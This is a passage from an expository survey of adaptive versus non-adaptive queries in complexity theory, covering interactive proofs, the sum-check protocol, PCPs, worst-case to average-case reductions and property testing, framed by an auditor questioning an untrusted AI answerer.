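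The true counts rank highest among the counts of all valid records. If a small circuit describes the record, a solver can therefore recover them one bit at a time, by asking whether some valid record begins with the bits found so far followed by a 1. Randomised checking can test an exponentially long record by reading small parts of it. If no small circuit describes the record, the record itself is a hard function, which the procedure can use to construct the next one. Without a limit on rounds, the solver would have to identify the last valid record in dictionary order, and the known ways of doing that need a stronger oracle.

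### When answers are longer than one bit

Gottlob's theorem assumes that each answer is a yes or a no. Schnoebelen, in *Oracle Circuits for Branching-Time Model Checking*, showed that trees whose nodes pass on longer answers can decide everything in P^NP. Even a chain can do this, because each node receives all the earlier answers, uses them to write its own query, and passes them on with its own answer added. The graph looks simple only because each arrow carries all the answers so far. A tree of sub-questions with paragraph-long answers could hide the same dependence on earlier answers.

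Schnoebelen also found restrictions that make such trees easier. If each query uses only one bit from each answer it receives, O(log² n) adaptive queries are enough. If it uses only one bit in total, O(log n) are enough. In both cases, the query itself can select which bits to use.

These restrictions came from *model checking*, which tests whether a system of states and transitions satisfies a formula about its possible futures. For example, the question might be whether the system can follow a path on which condition F holds after three steps and condition G does not hold after five. F and G may also be questions about possible futures, so the solver first answers each of them for every state and records each answer as one bit. To answer the outer question, it then looks for a suitable path, using one bit for F, from the state reached after three steps, and one for G, from the state reached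 after five.

Schnoebelen shortens long chains of such formulas by merging a node with the one below it. This requires preparing a version of each outer question for every state it might consult and both values of the bit there. Repeated merging leaves a tree with logarithmically many levels, so the solver needs O(log n) parallel rounds or, by Castro and Seara's theorem, O(log² n) adaptive queries. Schnoebelen proved that model checking for this logic is complete for O(log² n) queries and believed it was the first natural problem shown to be so.

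## 1985–2014: questioning an answerer that may lie

An oracle always tells the truth, but suppose the auditor's AI system tries to make the auditor believe its answers whether or not there is a fraud. The auditor then needs questions that expose lies as well as questions that yield information. It also matters whether the system sees the later questions before it answers the earlier ones.

Complexity theorists call such an answerer a *prover* and the questioner a *verifier*. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of some claim. The verifier may toss coins. The prover, unlike an oracle, has a memory, so its reply may depend on everything the verifier has asked so far. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic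 Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, set two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3, whatever its strategy.

Completeness is *perfect* if the verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim. Theorists also use "soundness" for the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, so a lower number is better.

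A verifier that tosses no coins gains nothing by asking questions, even adaptive ones. The prover can work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation in one message, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out. The verifier then only has to check that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers. A conversation that can be checked this way is a short proof, so the verifier can confirm only claims in NP.

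### Secret coins and public coins

Coin flips help with claims like "these two graphs are different, even if we rename the nodes", for which nobody knows short proofs in general. The University of Waterloo's *Randomized Verification* describes a test in which the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles the names of its nodes, and asks the prover which graph it came from. The prover can always tell if the graphs really differ, but can only guess if they don't. The verifier can send 20 such copies at once, and a lying prover has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly for all of them.

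A prover can show that two graphs differ even when the verifier's coin tosses are public, although the test seems to depend on keeping them secret. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, the verifier, Arthur, cannot keep secrets, and his messages to the prover, Merlin, consist only of the results of his latest coin tosses. Merlin's proof uses a method from Babai and Moran (1988) for showing that a set is large.

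Merlin wants to convince Arthur that two six-node graphs, neither with any symmetry, differ in more than the names of their nodes. Each graph has 6! = 720 versions with the names shuffled. If the graphs are the same apart from names, they share the same 720 versions, and otherwise they have 1,440 between them. Arthur draws 10,000 graphs at random, allowing repeats, from the 2^15 = 32,768 graphs on six named nodes, and announces them. For as many as he can, Merlin gives a renaming that turns one of the original graphs into the graph on the list. He can match about 439 if the two graphs differ and about 220 if they don't, so Arthur accepts if Merlin matches at least 330. Merlin cannot fake a match, because Arthur checks every renaming. With larger graphs, matches would be far too rare, so Babai and Moran first map the possibilities to shorter strings, using a technique of Michael Sipser's.

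Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) used the same kind of size test in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* to convert any interactive proof into a public-coin one, adding only two messages. A verifier with private coins may base each question on hidden coins and all the answers so far, while Arthur's questions depend on neither. Choosing questions based on earlier answers therefore adds very little to what a verifier can confirm. It may still save the prover a lot of work. Arnon and Rothblum (2021) note in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that the conversion increases an honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor.

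### Why Arthur cannot hand over his list

Arthur could toss all his coins before the conversation starts, so his questions are non-adaptive by the definition used for oracles. But he usually has to reveal them one at a time, as in the *sum-check protocol*.

In this protocol, Merlin convinces Arthur of the total of a polynomial's values over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Let

f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y.

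Its four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. Arthur and Merlin calculate modulo 101, meaning that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. If Merlin is honest, the protocol runs like this:

1. Merlin adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. He sends the result, s(x) = 2x² + 3x + 2.
2. Arthur checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 7 = 9. He then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and tells Merlin. Since s(5) = 67, Merlin must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 67.
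3. Merlin sends u(y) = f(5, y) = 17y + 25. Arthur checks that u(0) + u(1) = 25 + 42 = 67.
4. Arthur draws a second random number, say 3. He works out for himself that f(5, 3) = 76, which matches u(3).

Now suppose Merlin claims a total of 18. He cannot send s, because s(0) + s(1) is 9, so he has to send some other polynomial, such as t(x) = 2x² + 2x + 7. This passes the first check, since t(0) + t(1) = 7 + 11 = 18. But if Arthur then draws 8, Merlin has to defend another false claim, that f(8, 0) + f(8, 1) is 50, when it is really 53.

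*SUMCHECK Quickie* (Feist, 2023) explains that Merlin escapes only if Arthur happens to draw a number where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. In the first round, the two polynomials have degree 2 and agree on at most two of the 101 numbers. In the second round, they have degree 1 and agree on at most one. Merlin's chance of escaping is therefore at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the bound would be about one in 770 million billion.

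If Merlin knows in advance that Arthur's first number is 5, the lie always works. The polynomial t gives the total he wants and agrees with s at 5, where both equal 67. His claim is true from then on, so he can send 17y + 25 and pass the remaining checks honestly. He can do the same for any first number r by adding to s a polynomial that is zero at r. Arthur's questions are as random as before, and the only change is that Merlin sees one of them before he commits to an answer.

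Arthur can, however, publish a shortlist of 50 possible first numbers in advance, as long as he picks from it only after Merlin has sent his polynomial. A false polynomial agrees with the true one on at most two of the 50, so Merlin's chance of escaping in that round is still at most 4 per cent.

In the test for different graphs, Arthur can reveal everything because he speaks only once and Merlin has nothing to commit to beforehand. Babai and Moran suggest that humanity could replace Arthur's message with an agreed, certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter. Later generations could then check Merlin's reply as a proof. They note that this would not work if Arthur had to move after Merlin.

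Cryptographers get around this with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. They compute each of Arthur's numbers from Merlin's messages so far, using a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. Merlin can then write out the whole conversation alone, but he must fix his polynomial before he can learn the next number. Making Arthur's questions depend on the answers replaces the waiting. The numbers must come from a large range, or Merlin could try false polynomials until one produced a number that let it pass Arthur's check.

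### What rounds are worth

With 100 variables, adding up the polynomial's values directly would take 2^100 evaluations. In the sum-check protocol, Arthur sends 100 random numbers and needs to evaluate the polynomial at only one random point, as a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains. If the polynomial is built from a logical formula to equal 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for the others, the total is the number of satisfying assignments. Merlin can therefore prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving that this total is zero.

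In December 1989, Lund and colleagues gave an interactive proof protocol for the *permanent* of a table of 0s and 1s, overturning most theorists' belief that such proofs could confirm little beyond NP. If the table records which of N boys and N girls are willing to dance together, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone with a willing partner. The verifier breaks the claim into claims about smaller tables, then repeatedly merges two claims into one. For each merge, it asks for a polynomial that takes the two claimed values at 0 and 1, then tests that polynomial at a random point.

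Less than two weeks later, according to a timeline from Boston University, Adi Shamir extended the method to all of *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, and it is also the class of problems that can be decided by a debate between two provers arguing opposite sides. Interactive proofs cannot go further, because a computer with polynomial memory can find Merlin's best chance of success by working through the tree of possible conversations, averaging over Arthur's coin tosses and taking the maximum over Merlin's replies. The proofs in Shamir's *IP=PSPACE* (1990) use only public coins and have perfect completeness, so a verifier gets the full power of interaction with questions that never depend on the answers.

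This work also shows how black-box results can mislead. Lance Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP claims, such as those that no short proof of a certain kind exists, have no interactive proofs. Sum-check avoids this obstacle because Arthur can turn a formula into a polynomial, which he cannot do with an unknown oracle. Proofs about computations that consult an oracle therefore need other methods.

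Shamir's proofs use polynomially many rounds. Babai and Moran proved that if the number of messages is constant, it can be reduced to two, Arthur's coin tosses and Merlin's reply. Moving Arthur's message first is not enough to achieve this. Suppose that Merlin sends 100 bits, Arthur sends a random number, and Merlin replies. Suppose also that if the claim is false, each possible first message lets Merlin win for at most 1 per cent of Arthur's numbers. If Arthur went first, Merlin could search all 2^100 messages for one that lets him win with Arthur's number.

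Arthur therefore sends 60 random numbers at once. Merlin must choose one first message for all of them and then win in more than half of the cases. The chance that a given message suits at least 30 of the numbers is at most 2^60 × (1/100)^30 = 5^(−60). Even if Merlin has 2^100 messages to choose from, the chance that any of them works is less than one in 600 billion.

Moving another of Arthur's messages forward would require many copies of each of these 60 cases, and over 100 rounds the number of copies would become astronomical. To limit this growth, Babai and Moran have Arthur choose one copy at random and continue only with that one. This halves the number of messages in a public-coin proof of any length. Because each halving makes the messages longer, the method can reduce the number of rounds by any constant factor but cannot reduce a polynomial number of rounds to a constant number.

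Two-message proofs probably can't confirm the unsatisfiability of every unsatisfiable formula. They confirm only claims in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved that the hierarchy would collapse to that level if such proofs existed for all unsatisfiable formulas. A version of sum-check with a constant number of rounds would cause the same collapse.

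When the verifier tosses few coins, the number of rounds can be cut by slightly more than a constant factor. *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2022) showed that if a verifier tosses r coins, O(r/log r) public-coin rounds are enough, however many the original proof had. Leshkowitz argued that any substantial improvement would give two-message proofs that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable, checkable in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Such proofs seemed out of reach in 2022. The October 2026 algorithms for SAT can now determine unsatisfiability within that time without a prover when the clauses have bounded size, so the argument has to rely on formulas with longer clauses.

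### When Merlin writes everything down first

Arthur could reveal all his questions at once if Merlin had already committed to his answers. In the example with f, Merlin could write a book containing his first polynomial and, for each of the 101 numbers Arthur might draw, the polynomial he would send next. Arthur would ask for the first page and the page for the number 5 at the same time. Seeing the 5 would no longer help Merlin, because he could not change the first page.

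The book's answers don't depend on earlier questions, so it behaves like an oracle again, although many of its answers may be false. It contains 102 polynomials for two variables, but it would need more than 10^198 polynomials for 100 variables.

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a written proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and others proved in 1992, shows that claims in NP have short proofs of this kind. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) states the theorem for the claim that a circuit of size n is satisfiable. The proof has polynomial length, and the verifier can check it with O(log n) coin tosses and a constant number of queries. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false, it accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever proof it is given.

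A verifier that makes a constant number of queries loses little by fixing the positions in advance. Flattening can turn a verifier that reads three bits adaptively into one that reads at most seven bits at fixed positions.

### Three bits: 1/2 against 5/8

Guruswami, Lewin and colleagues proved in *A Tight Characterization of NP with 3 Query PCPs* (1998) that a verifier with perfect completeness that reads three bits can have soundness arbitrarily close to 1/2 if it chooses the positions adaptively. If it fixes the positions in advance, it cannot do better than 5/8 unless P = NP.

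Uri Zwick proved the limit of 5/8 with an algorithm. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, a non-adaptive check is a condition on three bits of the proof. If the claim is true, some proof satisfies all these conditions. Zwick's algorithm takes any list of three-bit conditions that can all be satisfied at once and finds, in polynomial time, a proof that satisfies at least 5/8 of them. If soundness were below 5/8, no proof of a false claim could satisfy that many. Running the algorithm and counting the satisfied conditions would therefore decide whether the claim was true, so P would equal NP. Trevisan's *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* had earlier used the same kind of argument to prove a limit of 0.514, which was the first sign that non-adaptive checks could not reach 1/2.

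Håstad had already designed a non-adaptive check with soundness close to 1/2. It reads three bits and tests whether the number of 1s is odd or, in some cases, even, so a random proof passes half the time. The check lacks perfect completeness because it rejects a correct proof with a probability that can be as small as we like but not zero. If a correct proof always passed, the conditions would be a system of linear equations with a solution, and a computer could find one by the elimination method taught in school.

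To get perfect completeness, a non-adaptive check has to be more lenient. Håstad's *On the NP-Hardness of Max-Not-2* (2014) uses a check that accepts unless exactly two of the three bits it reads are 1. It accepts 000 and the four patterns with an odd number of 1s, so a random proof passes with probability 5/8. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of such conditions that can all be satisfied from lists where no proof satisfies noticeably more than 5/8 of them. Non-adaptive checks can therefore come as close as we like to Zwick's limit. Ryan O'Donnell and Yi Wu had already proved this under an extra conjecture, and the best earlier result without one was 20/27, or about 0.74.

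An adaptive check can be stricter without becoming a linear equation. For example, a verifier might read bit a, then test whether b = c if a is 0, or whether b = d if a is 1. It reads only three bits, and a random proof passes half the time. A non-adaptive verifier would have to read all four bits to run the same test.

An adaptive verifier with soundness close to 1/2 needs 20 independent checks, which read 60 bits, to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million. A non-adaptive verifier with soundness close to 5/8 needs 30 checks, which read 90 bits. If the verifier may very occasionally reject a correct proof, Håstad's earlier check also needs only 60 bits, so adaptivity does not reduce the number of bits read.

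More elaborate checks narrow the gap between adaptive and non-adaptive queries, even with perfect completeness. For any k, known constructions bring the chance of accepting a false claim close to 2^(−k²) by reading either k² + 4k bits at positions fixed in advance or k² + 2k bits at positions chosen adaptively. For k = 10, the non-adaptive check reads 140 bits and the adaptive one reads 120.

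## 1990–2026: questioning an answerer that is right only on most questions

Suppose the auditor's AI system doesn't try to deceive anyone, but it answers 1 per cent of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. The auditor needs the answer to one particular question, which may be among the 1 per cent. Repeating the question doesn't help if the system gives the same wrong answer every time, so the auditor has to ask other questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original one.

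A *worst-case to average-case reduction* is a polynomial-time solver that decides every input of some problem, with a small chance of error, by querying any answerer that is right on all but a small fraction of questions. The solver must use randomness because the wrong answers may be anywhere. If it always asked the same questions about a given input, the answerer might be wrong on all of them. The solver would therefore have to reach the right verdict even if every reply were "don't know", so it would not need the answerer.

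Cryptographers would like such a reduction for SAT. A cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break, so they need problems that are hard on typical inputs. But P ≠ NP would guarantee only that SAT is hard on some inputs.

### A random line through the question

A *random self-reduction* solves one instance of a problem by asking about random instances of the same problem. *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (Feigenbaum and Fortnow, 1993) defines a non-adaptive version, in which the solver writes k questions using the input and its coin tosses, and must compute the right answer from the k replies with probability at least 3/4. The distribution of each question, taken alone, may depend only on the length of the input, so the chance that at least one reply is wrong is at most k times the answerer's error rate, whatever the input.

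The permanent has a reduction like this. To compute the permanent of an n-by-n table, we multiply n entries, one from each row and column, and add up the products for all the ways of choosing them. Let M be the table with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7). Its permanent is 3×7 + 5×2 = 31. To find this without asking about M, a solver working modulo 101 picks a random table C, say with rows (10, 4) and (6, 20), and asks about three tables on the line M + tC:

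| t | Rows of M + tC | Permanent modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (13, 9), (8, 27) | 19 |
| 2 | (23, 13), (14, 47) | 51 |
| 3 | (33, 17), (20, 67) | 26 |

Each product has two factors, so the permanent along this line is a polynomial in t of degree 2, and three values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is 3×19 − 3×51 + 26 = −70, which is 31 modulo 101.

Each of the three tables is uniformly random by itself, because C is. Any two together reveal M; for example, doubling the first and subtracting the second gives M. The solver picks C before it hears any answers, so its list of questions is fixed in advance. A 100-by-100 table takes 101 questions, with arithmetic modulo a larger prime. If the answerer is wrong about one table in 1,000, the solver gets a wrong answer to at least one question at most 10.1 per cent of the time. The solver can make the risk of a wrong result as small as it likes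 by taking a majority vote over enough runs.

Computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and it is about as hard on random tables as on the worst ones. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that complete problems for PSPACE and EXP also have random self-reductions. The method applies to SAT in a way, since every yes-or-no function on n bits agrees with some polynomial of degree at most n. But the values of that polynomial at random points are not answers to SAT questions, and nobody knows how to get them from a SAT oracle.

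### Auditing a batch by its number of yes answers

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Their proof uses the reduction to let Merlin, an untrusted prover, convince Arthur, the verifier, that a formula is unsatisfiable.

Suppose the reduction asks ten questions per run. Arthur runs it on F 9,000 times, with fresh random bits each time, and sends Merlin all 90,000 questions at once. Merlin answers them and supplies a satisfying assignment for every yes. Arthur checks the assignments and requires all 9,000 runs to conclude that F is unsatisfiable.

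Merlin cannot pass off an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, but he can answer no about a satisfiable one. Arthur catches this by counting the yes answers. The first question of each run has the same distribution for every F of a given length, so the share of first questions whose correct answer is yes is also the same. If that share is 40 per cent, about 3,600 of the 9,000 first questions should have the answer yes, and chance will rarely move this number by more than 150. Arthur requires Merlin to answer yes to more than 3,000 of them, and applies the same test to the other nine positions, using the right share for each.

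Arthur can first make the reduction's own errors negligible by repeating it. If F is satisfiable, Merlin then has to hide at least one yes answer in every run. That takes at least 9,000 lies across ten positions, so some position contains at least 900. To still show more than 3,000 yes answers in that position, Merlin would need more than 3,900 questions there whose true answer is yes, which is over 300 more than expected. The chance of this in at least one of the ten positions is less than one in 48 million.

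For k questions per run, 9k³ runs are enough. The number of lies Merlin needs grows in proportion to the number of runs, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Unlike the exact count in the census argument, which determined every answer, the approximate count here allows some lies, but not one in every run.

Arthur cannot work out the 40 per cent himself, so he needs it as a hint, which is the same for all formulas of a given length. The hint can also include a set of coin tosses that works for all of these formulas, and Merlin's reply is then a short proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof that can be checked with a hint, and by Yap's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

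### Questions that depend on the formula

The audit fails if the share of yes answers varies with F. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) point out in *Average-Case Complexity* that the proof fails if the distribution of the questions shifts with the input by even an exponentially small amount. A reduction can also be useful without disguising its input, as long as it works despite the answerer's errors.

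Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, removed the restriction on how the questions may depend on the input. Suppose that a solver with a fixed list of questions could decide every input of an NP-complete problem by querying any answerer that is right on most inputs of some problem in NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level.

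In their proof, Arthur has to find the share of yes answers for the particular F. He puts one of the reduction's questions at a random place among a million randomly drawn questions, whose share of yes answers he knows from a hint. If that share is 40 per cent, Merlin can hide about 4,000 of the 400,000 yes answers before the count looks suspicious. Merlin doesn't know which question Arthur cares about, so if its answer is yes, he hides it with a probability of only about 1 per cent. Arthur repeats this for many of the reduction's questions to estimate the share for F, and then runs the original audit.

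This works only if Merlin cannot pick out Arthur's question, and he might if the reduction queries some questions about F far more often than chance would. Suppose the reduction makes 20 queries and still works when the answerer is wrong on 1 per cent of questions. Call a question *heavy* if the reduction queries it more than 2,000 times as often as a single random draw would produce it. At most 1 per cent of all questions can be heavy, because otherwise the reduction would make more than 20 queries. The reduction must therefore reach the right verdict even with an answerer that fails on every heavy question. So Arthur can fill in "no" for all the heavy questions and ignore Merlin's answers to them.

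The remaining questions may still be up to 2,000 times as likely as random ones. Arthur needs a batch about four million times as large to hide them equally well, which is polynomial but hardly practical.

Arthur also has to find out which questions are heavy. Merlin can prove that a question is heavy with a size test, by showing that many of the reduction's coin tosses lead to it, but there is no good test for proving that a question is not heavy. Arthur therefore first verifies what share of the reduction's questions are heavy, then requires Merlin to identify about that many. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) simplified this step by having Arthur verify a histogram of the questions' probabilities and read off which ones are heavy.

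The theorem also covers *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Almost all cryptography depends on them. Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues derived a collapse to the second level for these functions in *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2006). Arthur needs no hint in their proof, because he can generate random questions whose answers he already knows by choosing an x and computing f(x).

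### Lies that pay for later lies

Now suppose the second question in each run depends on the first answer. After a yes, the second question is about a formula that is usually unsatisfiable, and after a no, it is about one that is usually satisfiable. When Merlin hides a yes in the first position, the second question changes, and its answer is now probably yes. The second position then has more yes answers than Arthur expects, and Merlin can hide the surplus to spoil other runs. Arthur's hint doesn't help, because it covers only runs in which the earlier answers were correct.

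Feigenbaum and Fortnow calculated how fast this surplus can grow. For m runs of k rounds each, let s be √(km). Merlin can spoil about 4s runs in the first round without being caught, another 8s in the second, and so on, doubling each round. Arthur is safe only if the total, about 2^(k+2)·s, is less than m. Ten rounds therefore require about 168 million runs instead of 9,000, and 100 rounds require more than 10^63. So the audit still works for O(log n) rounds, even with polynomially many questions in each, but not for a polynomial number of rounds.

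Buss and Hay's proof for several rounds avoided this problem by using exact counts. But Arthur knows only the average number of yes answers to expect, so he cannot distinguish a single missed yes from chance variation.

Questions fixed in advance are thus weaker than an adaptive series, and the theorems derive this weakness from the fact that fixed questions are easier to check. If fixed questions to a mostly reliable answerer could settle SAT, Arthur's check would turn them into short proofs of unsatisfiability, which few theorists believe exist. The argument does not extend to long adaptive reductions because nobody knows how to check them.

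The audit depends on yes answers having proofs and on Arthur knowing roughly how many yes answers to expect. If every answer can be checked individually, adaptive questions are no harder to audit than fixed ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of inverting a one-to-one function that reaches every possible output. Each query has one right answer, which Arthur can check by computing the function. He can therefore announce his coin tosses and let Merlin write out the whole adaptive run.

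Akavia and colleagues announced a theorem about adaptive reductions to inverting a function, for functions where Arthur can verify how many inputs lead to a given output. Their *AGGM errata* explain that a prover could cheat in one round of some runs to gain slack in a later round, then use that slack to cheat in other runs. They retracted the general claim in 2010 but kept their non-adaptive theorem and the case where each output comes from only polynomially many inputs. *On Basing Size-Verifiable One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (Bogdanov and Brzuska, 2015) gave a correct proof of the retracted claim. Oded Goldreich, one of the four researchers who had made the claim, called the new approach "exactly" the opposite of theirs. They had tried to force the prover to return one particular input for each output, while Bogdanov and Brzuska let the prover return any input that works.

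### What adaptive questions can do

*The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 1994) uses a version of the threshold game to prove that adaptive random self-reductions are more powerful than non-adaptive ones in general. Each input length n has a secret threshold, and the problem is to decide whether an input x has reached it. An adaptive solver finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Its questions are the same for every x, so they reveal nothing about x. A fixed list must include x, as in the original game, but a short list will rarely include x if no question may reveal anything about it. With 20-bit inputs and 1,000 questions, we can choose the threshold so that a non-adaptive solver is wrong about some input more than 49.9 per cent of the time.

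This example is about disguising the question and has little bearing on correcting errors. The first question is always about the same midpoint, so an answerer that is wrong about that midpoint sends the search into the wrong half.

Problems of this kind exist inside NP if randomised exponential-time algorithms cannot solve every problem whose yes answers have exponentially long checkable proofs. The threshold in these problems is the first satisfying assignment of a formula, with one formula for each length. Nobody has shown that any of these problems is NP-complete.

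However, adaptivity cannot always make up for a missing question. If the oracle evaluates a polynomial of degree k over a large finite field, its values at any k + 1 points fixed in advance determine the polynomial. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that no random self-reduction, even an adaptive one, can succeed with only k questions, because k values do not restrict the value at any other point.

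The most useful adaptive reductions concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that an algorithm that finds short vectors in random lattices of a certain kind could be used to approximate the shortest vector in any lattice. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on this connection. Ajtai's reduction and several of its successors are adaptive, but they start from worst-case problems that are unlikely to be NP-hard, because those problems have short proofs for both yes and no answers.

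Watson (2010), in *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP*, established a black-box barrier by constructing an oracle relative to which no worst-case to average-case reduction for NP exists, adaptive or not. Russell Impagliazzo independently built an oracle relative to which every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs but some are hard in the worst case. These results are weaker evidence than a collapse of the hierarchy, because a reduction can exploit the structure of a particular problem, as Ajtai's does. Watson noted that finding evidence against adaptive reductions in general remained an open problem, and it still appears to be open. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the known barriers, and the collapse results it lists are for non-adaptive reductions.

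### Milder errors and efficient answerers

Recent work has made progress by assuming more about the answerer. *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory* (Nareddy and Mishra, 2025) shows that a fixed list of questions is enough for SAT if the errors fall at random places. Renaming a formula's variables doesn't affect whether it is satisfiable, so a solver can ask about many renamed versions and take the majority answer. If 45 per cent of all answers are wrong, 150,000 distinct versions of each 1,000-bit formula are enough to make the majority right for every such formula at once, except with negligible probability. Some formulas are so symmetric that they have too few distinct versions, but these are easy to solve directly.

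The method tolerates any error rate noticeably below one half, the rate at which the replies would be no more informative than coin tosses. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025), a later version of the paper, points out that the Bogdanov–Trevisan theorem doesn't apply, because the solver may fail for a tiny fraction of the possible error patterns. An adversary who could choose the pattern would make all the renamed versions of one formula wrong.

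*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gets around a similar barrier for machine learning with a reduction that works only for learners that use a limited number of examples. The barrier is a 2008 theorem that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if a non-adaptive black-box reduction could solve an NP-hard problem by querying a learning algorithm.

One can also assume that the answerer is an efficient program rather than an arbitrary oracle. Shuichi Hirahara used this assumption in 2021 to prove that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on typical inputs, then each can be solved on all inputs in time 2^(O(n/log n)). The goal is to replace this bound with polynomial time.

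Goldberg, Hu and colleagues showed that reaching that goal is equivalent to solving a problem about short programs. The problem is to tell whether a given string can be printed by a program of length s within t steps, or whether every program that prints it, even with extra time, is noticeably longer than s. The programs may toss coins and query an oracle from the hierarchy.

In the standard version of the task, the second case allows far more than t steps. If t is a million, it might allow a trillion. An efficient algorithm for this version exists exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy on typical inputs. In the mild version, the second case allows only t plus a polynomial in the string's length, perhaps 1,010,000 steps for a string of 100 bits. An efficient algorithm for that version exists exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy on every input. No one has proved that an efficient algorithm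 for the standard version would give one for the mild version. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which this implication fails, so no black-box argument can prove it.

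## 2003–2026: gaps proved by counting questions and rounds

Claims that fixed questions to SAT are weaker than adaptive ones depend on conjectures, because the solver might be able to work out the answers from the formulas themselves. But if each query looks up one entry in a hidden table, the solver cannot compute an entry it hasn't read. Theorists can therefore give the solver unlimited time, count only the look-ups, and prove gaps without relying on conjectures. The path-following problem, for example, can be solved with 21 adaptive look-ups but needs more than two million fixed ones.

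The proofs usually compare two kinds of random table that require different answers. If the entries the solver reads look the same in both, it can only guess. When the solver's list of positions is fixed in advance, the proof can deal with one set of positions at a time. An adaptive solver reads different positions in different tables, so it is much harder to analyse, and the known bounds for adaptive solvers are often weaker.

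### Dense graphs: at most about the square

Suppose a solver has to test whether the members of a social network can be divided into two groups with no friendships inside either group. In each query, it can pick two people and ask whether they are friends. In *property testing*, the solver must say yes with probability at least 2/3 if the network has the property. It must say no with probability at least 2/3 if the network is far from having it, meaning that more than some fraction ε of the answers to all possible queries would have to change to give the network the property. For networks in between, either answer is acceptable.

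Flattening would turn 20 adaptive questions into 1,048,575 fixed ones. In *Three Theorems regarding Testing Graph Properties*, Goldreich and Trevisan (2002) proved that, for any network property, a fixed list never needs more than about the square of the adaptive number. If the adaptive solver asks q questions and never rejects a network that has the property, a non-adaptive solver can pick 2q people at random and ask about every pair. This takes q(2q − 1) questions, or 780 for q = 20. Solvers that may err in both directions need only a constant factor more.

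The proof uses the fact that a graph property doesn't depend on people's names, which lets the solver shuffle the names at random before it starts. Any new person it then chooses to ask about is a random person it could have picked at the beginning. Twenty questions involve at most 40 people, so the solver can pick 40 people at random in advance and ask about all 780 pairs of them. These include every pair it could have chosen along the way.

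*Non-adaptive vs Adaptive Queries in the Dense Graph Testing Model* shows that squaring the number of queries is almost unavoidable for some properties. Goldreich and Wigderson (2021) start from a puzzle about two tables of random bits, each with, for example, 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The solver must tell whether the second table is a copy of the first with its rows and columns shuffled, or unrelated to it. Each row and column keeps its label when shuffled, and the solver can look up labels as well as cells.

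An adaptive solver uses 800 look-ups to read the labels of 200 random rows and 200 random columns in each spreadsheet. On average, four row labels and four column labels appear in both samples, so the solver can compare 16 cells with their counterparts. A non-adaptive solver can look up labels too, but its list of cells is fixed before the labels reveal which rows and columns correspond. If it lists 1,000 cells in each spreadsheet, the chance of any match is at most 1 per cent, and it would need about 10,000 in each to expect a single match. The adaptive solver needs fewer look-ups because it searches for matches among 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns rather than among 100 million cells.

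Goldreich and Wigderson then encode the spreadsheets in a graph, where the pattern of edges around a vertex serves as its label. This gives a property of n-vertex graphs that takes about √n · log n adaptive queries to test, but at least on the order of n fixed ones. They also found properties with every smaller gap. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) proves that the gap is also at most quadratic when the solver samples very long strings and reads selected bits of each, provided the property doesn't depend on the order of the positions.

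### MAX-CUT

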